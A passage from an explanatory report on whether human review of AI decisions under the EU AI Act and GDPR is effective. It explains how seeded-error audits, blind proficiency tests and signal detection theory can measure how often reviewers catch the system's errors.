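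The Commission must now cover Article 26 in the guidelines it has to write on the Act, which may eventually help reviewers. The guidelines would be a good place to clarify whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

### The test that data protection law already applies

Until December 2027, Keller's bank mainly has to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Human involvement takes a decision out of this category only if it is meaningful. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities explained that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

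In a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The bank therefore can't assume that Keller's click stops the process from counting as automated.

The GDPR test depends more than the AI Act's on what the reviewer does in the individual case. Someone who approves each file in 1.2 seconds would fail it, however well trained. The decision would then count as automated and be subject to the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions, whereas the AI Act requires effective oversight of a high-risk system whether or not a person takes the final decision. Neither law requires a detection rate. Under the GDPR, a reviewer who studies all the relevant data but misses most errors has still been meaningfully involved.

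### The draft standards

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the details that the AI Act leaves open. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the rules it covers. A standard's criteria for adequate oversight may therefore matter more in practice than the word "effectively" in Article 14.

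The draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026 as part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents includes headings for events that help a deployer monitor a system and for the "natural persons involved in review" in remote biometric identification. The second heading matches the only case in which Article 12 requires the log to identify reviewers.

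A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published its contents list with *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Some headings cover matters that Article 14 does not name, including "Overload and conflict" and "Reaction timeframe". For biometric systems, one heading covers how to keep the two reviewers independent. "Automation bias and human factors" contains two clauses, "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias".

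A test for automation bias could come very close to measuring error detection if it meant showing people wrong outputs and counting how many they accept. The heading does not make clear whether the test works this way, whether the provider must test people or only examine the screen design, whether the test happens before or after the sale, or whether it is compulsory. The clause is certainly short, because both automation-bias clauses and the start of the next topic are on the same page. The full draft is on sale from €105.20. DIN took comments on it until 7 October 2026, and the text may still change.

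According to its scope statement, the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, the British standards body, is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are mostly providers. Even a demanding test in the final standard might therefore examine the provider's product under the provider's conditions, and not Keller's review of it with sixteen cases to finish that day.

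AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025) with practical recommendations to use until the harmonised standards are ready. In December 2025 AESIA still described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together, so the drafters have split off oversight since then. AESIA plans to update its guide now that the amendment has passed. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight is also advice, but the EDPS will supervise the AI systems of the EU's own institutions under the Act, so those institutions have good reason to read it.

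### How an organisation could prove that its oversight works

Suppose an inspector visits Keller's bank in 2028 and asks for proof that it complies. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), the bank could either work through a checklist or show by experiment that its reviewers catch errors. Most real methods would probably fall between the two.

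Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items translated almost directly from Article 14: the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, the overseer has received adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor can check such items quickly and in the same way at every company. Keller's bank could tick all three even though Keller can't open the system that holds the payslips.

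A longer list could include access to source documents, particular skills or a maximum length for a review shift, but it would help only up to a point. Langer and colleagues point out that such requirements could be added, and made more specific, indefinitely. It is also unclear how often anyone should repeat the exercise. And many items would have the same weakness as the sign-off record, since a tick beside "training" shows only that a course took place.

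In an empirical test, overseers would work with the AI system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers noticed wrong outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. A company could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining an output, and keep the one that led to the best oversight. Such tests produce evidence of how well oversight works, but they require people who can design and interpret them, and the findings may not carry over from hiring to medicine, or from one version of the system to the next.

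Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist's result is not clear enough. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Keller's bank would clearly pass all three items, so nobody would order the experiment. Testing some organisations at random, or testing wherever an error would be especially harmful, would avoid this problem.

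They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its form of oversight was the best possible. Their paper is a short position paper for a workshop and has no data on what either method costs or achieves. Two of its three authors also worked on the paper by Sterz and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent.

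Compliance with the duty on automation bias is especially hard to prove. The provider must enable the overseer to remain aware of the bias, but the overseer usually works for somebody else. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means to write a psychological concept into law, and argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of over-reliance directly instead of requiring awareness of it, and propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research.

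Their doubt about awareness fits Skitka's flight simulation, in which students followed false instructions from an aid that they knew could be wrong. Someone can be aware of a bias and still act on it. It is also hard to show that bias caused a particular mistake. If Keller approves a loan based on a misread bonus, an inspector would have to know whether Keller would have misread the payslip without the AI system. A test could answer this over many cases by comparing people who see a wrong recommendation with people who see none.

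These problems strengthen the case for making tests of oversight compulsory. Green's proposal would similarly require agencies to show evidence before relying on human review. Article 15 of the AI Act already requires providers to declare an AI system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the safety of a loan decision depends on the system and Keller together, it is odd to require a figure only for the system. The requirement that oversight work "effectively" also seems to imply a need for some evidence of its effects.

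Whether a system's design lets people oversee it effectively is partly an empirical question. A provider could argue that Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, and that a sound design may be enough to show this. But if hardly any trained and attentive reviewers find the planted errors in a test, the claim that they could have found them becomes difficult to defend.

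The burden on lenders is the more serious objection. Reviewing forty test applications at fifteen minutes each would take every loan officer ten hours, not counting the time needed to prepare the cases. A large bank could absorb this more easily than a lender with three employees. Langer and colleagues note that uncertainty about compliance is already hardest on small businesses and could keep them from using AI at all. EU lawmakers have just relaxed the literacy duty for similar reasons, so they seem unlikely to add a testing duty soon.

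Providers and deployers could reduce the cost of testing by splitting the work. A provider could prepare one set of flawed cases and test whether trained people find the errors under good conditions, which would support its claim under Article 14. Each deployer could then run a smaller test with its own staff, caseload and access to documents, which are the concern of Article 26(2). Small lenders could share the same cases, as long as the answers did not leak.

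The present rules may even discourage voluntary tests. A deployer must report a risk and suspend the system once it has "reason to consider" that the risk exists. A test showing that loan officers at Keller's bank miss most of the serious errors may give the bank such a reason. The bank can more easily claim it had no such reason if it never runs the test.

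## How a seeded-error audit works

Data protection authorities have begun to recommend tests with planted errors, though the AI Act does not expressly require them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions to regularly inject anomalies into the work, provided this does not harm the people concerned or the reviewers' performance. In the UK, the ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, also suggests mystery shopping and says the reviewer should disagree with the misleading output. The final Dutch guidance came out in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

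These recommendations are only a few lines each. Airports and forensic laboratories have more practical experience. Many airports insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas has sent its own analysts invented cases since 2015.

A *seeded-error audit* estimates the detection rate by planting errors in reviewers' work under normal conditions and counting how many they catch. Suppose a city office pays housing benefit. An AI system reads each application, works out the monthly amount and drafts a decision. Twelve caseworkers each check about 40 drafts a day and approve, correct or reject them. The office wants to know how many wrong drafts get through.

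### Building the test cases

The office starts by listing the errors that matter. It can draw on decisions it has had to reverse, on complaints, and on faults that the system's provider has disclosed. It should also include mistakes in the applicant's favour, which rarely lead to complaints. The list might begin like this:

| Error in the draft | Result if a caseworker approves it | What would reveal it |
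|---|---|---|
| A misplaced comma turns a monthly wage of €1,450 into €14,500 | A family in need receives nothing | The wage slip |
| The system treats an empty address field as a missing answer, but the applicant's address is protected | The applicant receives a refusal | A note in the population register |
| The system still counts a child who moved out in March | The family receives too much and has to repay it | The household record |
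| The system applies last year's rent limit | The applicant receives €30 a month too little | The current rules |

The misplaced comma and the protected address are adapted from the Dutch Data Protection Authority's examples of things that a person can understand but an algorithm may misread.

The office can then alter the draft for a real application or invent an applicant. A real file is convincing, but a real person is waiting for the decision, and the office must make sure the altered version never reaches them. Inventing an applicant takes longer, because the office has to produce a wage slip, a rental contract and a plausible history. The Houston centre invents the people in its cases, with names, dates of birth and addresses, but takes the case numbers from the police department's records system. The benefits office should probably invent its applicants too, using real files as models.

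Each case needs an agreed answer. Two experienced caseworkers could examine it separately, with the whole file and no time limit, and the office could keep only the cases on which they agree. Without this check, the office may mark a correct answer as a mistake. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that an analyst in Houston found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it, so the analyst was right.

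Some test cases should contain no error. Otherwise a caseworker who rejects everything gets a perfect score, and anyone who recognises a test knows it contains an error. The Houston centre sent its blood-alcohol analysts 317 test cases, of which 89 were negative, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*.

### Planting them in the normal work

Suppose the office plants one flawed case among every 40 drafts and also plants a few sound ones. Each caseworker then reviews about one planted error a day, or 20 a month. This 2.5% rate is in the usual range. Airports add a fictitious threat to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Houston aims for 5% of each section's monthly casework.

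There are good reasons to keep the rate of planted errors low. At twelve minutes each, twelve planted errors a day take almost two and a half working hours away from real applicants. Frequent tests also encourage caseworkers to look for tests instead of errors. And planting errors makes errors more common, which may itself improve detection because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier. If the AI system gets 1% of drafts wrong, planting one error in every 40 drafts more than triples the share of flawed drafts that a caseworker sees. Airports project weapons partly to produce this effect. But it also means that the office can't assume the detection rate measured during the audit will stay the same once it stops planting errors.

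Caseworkers must not know which drafts are tests. Somebody outside the team should prepare the test cases, which should arrive through the usual queue, at irregular times and with ordinary file numbers. In Houston this is done by a quality division that is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management. Since 2017 its case software has been able to hide the tests from everyone else. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

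A careful reviewer may make enquiries, so the office has to prepare for them. Several Houston police officers have allowed the quality division to submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each test, so that the officer recognizes the case if an analyst calls with a question. The benefits office likewise needs a working telephone number for every invented applicant, and someone to answer it.

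A planted error that a caseworker misses must do no harm. The software has to stop an approved test case before it triggers a payment or enters the office's statistics, and the office should test this block before planting any errors. If developers retrain the AI system on caseworkers' decisions, they must leave out the test cases. The Houston centre had a similar problem with fingerprints, because a test print could end up in a national police database. It registers staff volunteers' prints under false names in the local database and builds its tests around property crimes, for which examiners search only that database.

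If a seeded error is added to a real case, someone must still review the case itself. When an airport screener spots a fictitious weapon, the system removes it and the screener examines the bag again, since it could contain a real one.

### Recording the answer, giving feedback and replacing the case

The office records whether the caseworker approved, corrected or rejected the draft, what they changed and how long they took. It also needs the reason for a rejection, because a caseworker who rejects the draft containing the wrong wage may have noticed only a spelling mistake.

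Immediate feedback tells the caseworker what was wrong while they still remember the case. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes airport systems that show a message when the screener detects a projected threat, misses one, or raises an alarm when the system projected nothing. The office could show a message such as "This was a test case. The wage slip shows €1,450." Immediate feedback also ends the deception quickly. But the caseworker can then warn colleagues, so an office that sends everyone the same case may have to delay feedback until all twelve have seen it.

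Managers need feedback too. In one Houston test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a box ticked to request a fingerprint examination. In response, the centre added another check for that box to the procedure.

Test cases become less useful as caseworkers come to recognize them. If every case goes once to each caseworker, the office needs about 20 new flawed cases a month. It can make many of them by changing the names, amounts and documents in old ones, though a caseworker who has learned to check the comma may then do better on the tests than on other errors. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues used about 1,000 threat images for each of two types of machine and replaced at least 10% of the images a year. Its screeners' scores rose over four years, but we can't tell from the data whether they got better at finding weapons or just remembered the pictures.

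### Telling a lack of opportunity from a lack of attention

Suppose the caseworkers miss half of the planted errors. To find out why, the office can use comparable test cases in three settings:

1. In ordinary work, caseworkers have the usual screen and the usual time, and don't know which drafts are tests.
2. In an announced test, they have the same screen and the same time, but know that some of the drafts in front of them contain errors.
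3. Under full conditions, they also know that it is a test, and they have every relevant document and as much time as they want.

The detection rates might come out like this:

| Planted error | Ordinary work | Announced test | Full conditions | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced comma | 50% | 90% | 95% | Attention |
| Protected address | 10% | 15% | 90% | Missing information or time |
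| Last year's rent limit | 5% | 10% | 15% | Competence |

When caseworkers are told that there are errors, and nothing else changes, they find most of the misplaced commas. They could therefore have caught these errors in ordinary work but didn't. The warning barely helps them catch the protected-address errors, but full conditions do, so in ordinary work they lacked something they needed. The office can identify what was missing by adding one thing at a time, such as access to the population register without extra time. If caseworkers still miss the old rent limit with the whole file and unlimited time, they probably don't know the current rules. The test case may also be faulty, so someone should check the agreed answer before booking a training course.

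Comparing only ordinary work with full conditions would take fewer resources. But if caseworkers did better under full conditions, auditors couldn't tell whether the reason was the extra documents and time or the extra attention.

Caseworkers would probably remember a case they had already seen, so each case should go to different caseworkers in different settings, assigned at random. All three settings should include cases without errors, because people who expect errors may simply reject more drafts.

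The EDPS and the Dutch authority both suggest having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. If caseworkers calculate the right amount on their own but approve a draft with the wrong amount, they do not lack competence.

A caseworker's lack of attention may be due to workload. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, analysed a four-month field study in which airport screeners examined images for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they had to examine many images per minute. In a laboratory experiment, screeners kept up their performance for an hour with or without breaks. The benefits office should therefore compare busy days with quiet ones before it concludes that its caseworkers are careless. People can also concentrate harder during an announced test than they could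 while reviewing 40 drafts every day.

Some caseworkers may notice an error and approve the draft anyway. The Dutch authority describes employment offices in Poland where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. Such reviewers might do much better in an announced test, where pointing out errors is safe. If they let a seeded error through out of fear, the office would mistake that fear for inattention. When giving feedback, the office can ask them whether they had seen the error.

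### Fictitious weapons at airports

*Threat image projection* is the best-studied example of planting errors in live work. A computer inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item. Real bombs are so rare that, without these inserted images, an airport could learn almost nothing about how often its screeners find them.

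Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. They first tested whether the scores measure anything stable about a person by randomly splitting each screener's answers in half and checking whether people who did well on one half also did well on the other. This gives the *reliability* of the scores, the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than luck.

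About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average detection rate was below 90%. A standard formula describes how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

`new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)`

If 100 images give a reliability of *r* = 0.7, 200 images give 0.82 and 50 give 0.54. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues strongly recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals.

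Easy images make the measurement worse. The screeners needed 93 images to reach 0.7 in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when their average score was higher. When almost every screener finds almost everything, the test can detect few differences between them. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average approaches 90%. Airports that do this can expect lower scores, even if their screeners are as good as before.

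A stable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake pictures. To check, Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 *covert tests*, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items in their baggage past the screeners. The screeners succeeded in 79% of the tests. Those who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests, even after adjusting for the type of item and the difficulty of the test. An increase of one standard deviation in the image score was associated with almost 50% higher odds of success. For a screener who would otherwise succeed in 79% of tests, that means succeeding in about 85%.

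This is good evidence that planted items can distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones, though it comes from one airport. An earlier study, by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017, found a moderate correlation between the two measures in one data set and none in another.

The absolute scores are less trustworthy. Screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled ones, so a screener who detects 90% of the projected threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones. The airport also had no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners stop many bags for harmless reasons such as a large bottle of water. As Buser's thesis explains, people who are quicker to raise an alarm have a higher detection rate even if they are no better at spotting threats. They would do well on both projected images and covert tests, which may partly explain the link between the two.

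Many of the images also look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from an airport. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they found that 24% of the images had visible artefacts, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. They also found that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The figure was 8% for images of bags and suitcases and 65% for images of loose items in a tray.

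If screeners were finding the artefacts and not the weapons, their scores would not show how well they find weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They mixed the same 600 images with many harmless ones and gave them to 83 other screeners in a simulated screening task. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Perhaps people notice an odd angle before they know what the object is, but see that a bomb passes through a shoe only after they have noticed the bomb.

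The overall effect was small. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate on projected images would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The contents of the bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points, which is important because a terrorist would presumably choose a full bag. These estimates depend on assumptions about cause and effect. Newer scanners with several views or 3D images may also produce other artefacts.

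For the benefits office, this suggests that planting errors that are too easy to find may be a bigger problem than slightly odd paperwork. If the office plants a wage of €14,500 in a file with one document, it will learn little about how often caseworkers find a wrong figure in a file with thirty.

### Blind samples and recognised tests

Laboratories have long used *proficiency testing*, which checks their work with samples whose contents the organisers know. Staff know they are being tested in an *open* test, but in a *blind* test they take the sample for ordinary work. Open tests are the usual kind. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) stated that analysts in every US crime laboratory knew when they were taking a proficiency test.

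People who know about a test can give it special treatment. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it would analyse an ordinary sample only once. There are also anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments for the test. The result shows what the laboratory can do at its best, much as the announced test does in the benefits office.

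In a 1977 US study summarised by Hundl and colleagues, laboratories received both open samples and blind ones that resembled routine submissions. They made more errors on the blind samples, both by missing things that were there and by reporting things that were not. Laboratory methods have improved a great deal since then.

Evidence from clinics in Tanzania is similar. *The implementation of an external quality assurance method for point-of-care tests* compared clinic staff's results with rapid syphilis tests on open test panels with an external check on dried blood spots. In the last three months, every clinic scored 100% on the panels. One health centre averaged 79% on the panels over seven months, but in the external check it had found only 37.5% of the positive samples. The clinic with the worst panel score did well in the external check. Panel scores, whether high or low, were therefore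 a poor guide to the clinics' routine work, although the individual percentages are imprecise because each clinic had so few positive samples.

Blind tests work only if people fail to recognise them. Suppose that caseworkers recognise a share *q* of the planted errors as tests and catch all of those, while they catch the rest at their usual rate *h*. The audit will then show

`measured detection rate = q + (1 − q)·h`

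If reviewers normally catch 60% of errors and recognise a fifth of the tests, the office will measure 68%. The distortion is larger for a weak reviewer. Someone who normally catches 10% would appear to catch 28%.

Small details can reveal that a case is a test. Houston's quality division submitted 973 test cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and identified 51 as tests, including 31 in the seized-drugs section. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. Fired bullets looked "too clean", and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. Two analysts who worked near each other received the same drug sample and noticed that their measurements were almost identical.

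The quality division has since written forms with the wrong hand and used street drugs that the police were about to destroy. To learn what gives its tests away, it gives analysts a gift card for spotting one and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues admit that this made analysts extremely alert to the programme, which is a serious drawback. The benefits office could instead ask caseworkers, after the feedback, whether they had suspected a test. It should report results with and without the suspected cases, because leaving them out could exclude the work of its most observant caseworkers.

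All 901 completed cases in Houston had satisfactory results, but "satisfactory" includes more than correct answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 cases in which examiners had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" in 119 of 386 comparisons of items from the same gun, and in 106 of 143 comparisons of items from different guns. The centre accepts this answer when the marks are too poor to decide, and it had deliberately made some of the items difficult.

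A caseworker can do something similar by asking the applicant for another document. This prevents a wrong payment but leaves the applicant waiting for rent money. Before the audit, the office should decide when such a request is justified, and it should count these requests separately from corrections.

### What to tell the staff

Planting a false application in somebody's queue is a deception, and staff may reasonably object to it. The practice is easier to defend if staff know the programme exists. The airport's screeners knew that it used projected images to monitor them, and Houston's analysts know that some of their cases are invented, though neither group knows which ones are fake. The benefits office could tell caseworkers in advance roughly how often it will test them, who will see the results and what will happen after a miss.

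An office might keep the audit completely secret because a warning makes people more careful, so the results would overstate how well they worked before. This matters if the office wants a one-time measure of its past performance, but much less if the programme is permanent, because testing is then part of normal working conditions. Secrecy is also hard to maintain once anyone has received feedback, and staff who discover a hidden programme will have good reason to distrust the next announcement.

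Caseworkers may know about the programme without consenting to it. Few can turn down a condition of their job, so a signed form is weak evidence of consent, and limits on how managers use the results protect staff better. After the airport's covert tests, the testers discussed the outcome with the screeners and then reassessed how difficult the test had been. An office could give its caseworkers the same chance to challenge a test case.

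Punishing people for missed errors is probably unwise. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Caseworkers who fear a penalty can protect themselves by rejecting more drafts, including sound ones, and applicants would then wait longer. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an analysis of their causes instead of scapegoating. Without that analysis, the audit can create a moral crumple zone of its own, in which a caseworker is blamed for a low score that resulted from her lack of access to a register.

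Individual scores also take a long time to become reliable. The airport's screeners needed between 159 and 324 images for their scores to reach the reliability of 0.8 that Buser and colleagues recommend before a score has consequences. If the same numbers applied to benefit decisions, a caseworker who meets 20 planted errors a month would need eight to sixteen months.

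## How many planted errors are enough, and how to score the answers

After a month of testing, the benefits office knows which planted errors its caseworkers caught. It can't judge the caseworkers on that alone, because one who rejected every draft would have caught every error. NASA tests the inspectors who look for cracks in spacecraft parts, and for the same reason it requires every test to estimate the false-alarm rate too, as Koshti, Parker and colleagues explain in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (2021).

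### Sensitivity and criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that human oversight can't be effective unless people detect errors reliably. It proposes studying this with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to describe decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. The theory separates *sensitivity* (how well a person can tell flawed work from sound work) from *response bias* (how readily they report an error given the evidence they see).

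Imagine that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in a caseworker. Flawed drafts arouse more on average, but some sound drafts look odd and some flawed ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. The caseworker rejects a draft when the suspicion passes a certain threshold, called the *criterion*. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and two numbers describe the reviewer:

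`d' = z(h) − z(f)`

`c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2`

Here *h* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity *d'* ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so it is zero for someone who can't tell flawed drafts from sound ones. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for people who are reluctant to reject drafts and negative for those who reject them readily.

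Suppose two of the caseworkers, Adler and Brandt, each catch 80% of the planted errors, while a third person rejects nine drafts in ten without reading them:

| Reviewer | *h* | *f* | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Brandt | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Rejects nine in ten, unread | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

Scored on planted errors alone, Adler and Brandt tie and the third person comes first. But Adler wrongly rejects two of 40 sound drafts, while Brandt wrongly rejects 16. If Brandt cut false alarms to Adler's 5% just by becoming more reluctant to reject drafts, the theory predicts that Brandt would catch only 29% of the errors.

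The two measures also help in choosing a remedy. Brandt probably needs better documents or training. Another caseworker might be as sensitive as Adler but reject a draft only when almost certain it is wrong, perhaps for fear of punishment. With a criterion of 1.5, that person would catch about 40% of the errors and raise hardly any false alarms. More training in housing law would not help that person much, but it might help if management said clearly that caseworkers may overrule the system.

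A high detection rate can hide a high false-alarm rate, and AI reviewers provide an extreme example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of AI models checking compliance work, five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The models could always see the evidence that exposed each error, and they caught at least 99% of the errors on average. But when the customer reviews did not state which restaurant they described, false-alarm rates ranged from 22% to 98%, depending on the model and on the account of the work that came with the recommendation. Adding a detailed account of the supposed checks raised the average false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well (*d'* was 2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), but they were more inclined to flag any recommendation (*c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59).

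Extra suspicion may be worthwhile if missed errors are serious. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that in 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed account would prevent seven misses and add 105 false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Few real queues are half flawed. If only 1% of the items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

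People's criteria can also shift without any visible change in their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations didn't significantly change accuracy or *d'*, but people who received them needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Because the participants were looking for themes and not for AI errors, we can't tell from this experiment whether recommendations make reviewers reject more or less.

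The false-alarm rate also helps to explain a fall in detection. If caseworkers catch fewer errors late in the day, they may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to reject. According to *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025), a loss of sensitivity lowers the detection rate and raises the false-alarm rate, while a stricter criterion for rejecting lowers both. If there are almost no false alarms to begin with, they can't fall much further, and nobody can tell the two explanations apart.

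The office can measure false alarms with fairly little work. Each caseworker reviews about 800 real drafts a month, and nearly all of them are sound. Someone can check every draft a caseworker rejects, which would be about 40 a month for Adler, and count how many rejections were unjustified.

The office should still publish *h* and *f* next to *d'* and *c*, because *d'* and *c* rely on the assumption of bell curves. A caseworker either looks up a protected address in the register or doesn't, which is hardly a matter of degree. The function *z* also has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Analysts handle this with a small correction, such as counting 20 errors caught out of 20 as 20.5 out of 21.

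### How many planted errors a claim needs

Suppose the office wants to show that its caseworkers catch more than 90% of a certain kind of error. If the true rate were exactly 90%, they would catch two planted errors in a row with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and *n* in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at 29 errors. If the caseworkers catch all 29, either their rate is above 90% or something has happened that had less than a one-in-twenty chance. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. Higher targets need many more errors:

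| Rate to exceed | Planted errors needed, all caught | Chance of catching them all at exactly this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 4.7% |
| 95% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 5.0% |

NASA uses the first row. On crewed spacecraft, inspections of metal parts whose fracture could be critical must detect 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. Koshti and colleagues describe one accepted way for an inspector using a non-standard method to demonstrate this. It requires at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of that size. Their own method needs fewer, but it works only for instruments whose signal grows with the size of the flaw. The office can't use it because a caseworker's approval is a yes or no.

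The table applies only if reviewers catch every planted error. If the office wants to allow one miss, it needs 46 planted errors to support the 90% claim. It has to decide this before the test starts, because an office that plants 29, sees one miss and keeps adding errors until the result supports the claim will pass weak reviewers more than 5% of the time.

Good reviewers will also often fail this test. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, and even someone who catches 99% fails a quarter of the time. An office that fails therefore hasn't shown that its catch rate is above 90%, but the rate may still be that high.

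Showing that detection is poor takes far fewer cases. If caseworkers catch none of ten planted errors, the office can be 95% confident that their detection rate is below 26%. If they catch 14 out of 100, the 95% interval, calculated by the standard Wilson method, runs from about 8.5% to 22%. The office then knows that they miss most of these errors, though not whether they catch a tenth or a fifth. An office that suspects a serious problem can therefore start with a small test.

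### Scores for a team and for one person

The twelve caseworkers each get 20 planted errors a month, 240 in all. If they catch 144, or 60%, the 95% interval for the team's catch rate runs from about 54% to 66%. For a single caseworker who catches 12 out of 20, also 60%, it runs from 39% to 78%.

A monthly ranking would therefore mostly reflect luck. If all twelve caseworkers had a true detection rate of exactly 60%, the top scorer would typically catch 15 or 16 errors in a month and the bottom scorer eight or nine. The office needs about 150 planted errors per caseworker, or seven to eight months of testing, to have an 80% chance of telling someone who catches 60% from someone who catches 75%. The airport screeners needed similar numbers before their individual scores became reliable.

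The team's interval assumes that the office planted 240 different errors. If it sent the same 20 cases to all twelve caseworkers, it has 240 answers about only 20 errors. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, a handbook section on testing aircraft inspections, warns that inspecting the same cracks repeatedly is not equivalent to inspecting more cracks. In the extreme case, all twelve caseworkers catch the same 12 errors and miss the same eight, and the office learns no more about errors of this kind in general than if one person had taken the test.

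A team score should also reflect how much of the work each person does. AFGROW recommends choosing inspectors at random, in proportion to the number of inspections each performs. If a part-time caseworker handles a tenth as many drafts as Adler, the part-timer's results should count a tenth as much as Adler's.

A team score is enough for many purposes. NASA publishes standard flaw sizes for common inspection methods, based on what most qualified inspectors can find, partly because testing every inspector would take so many resources. The office can use the team score to decide whether caseworkers need access to the population register. It needs individual scores only to act on differences between people.

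### Error types and severity

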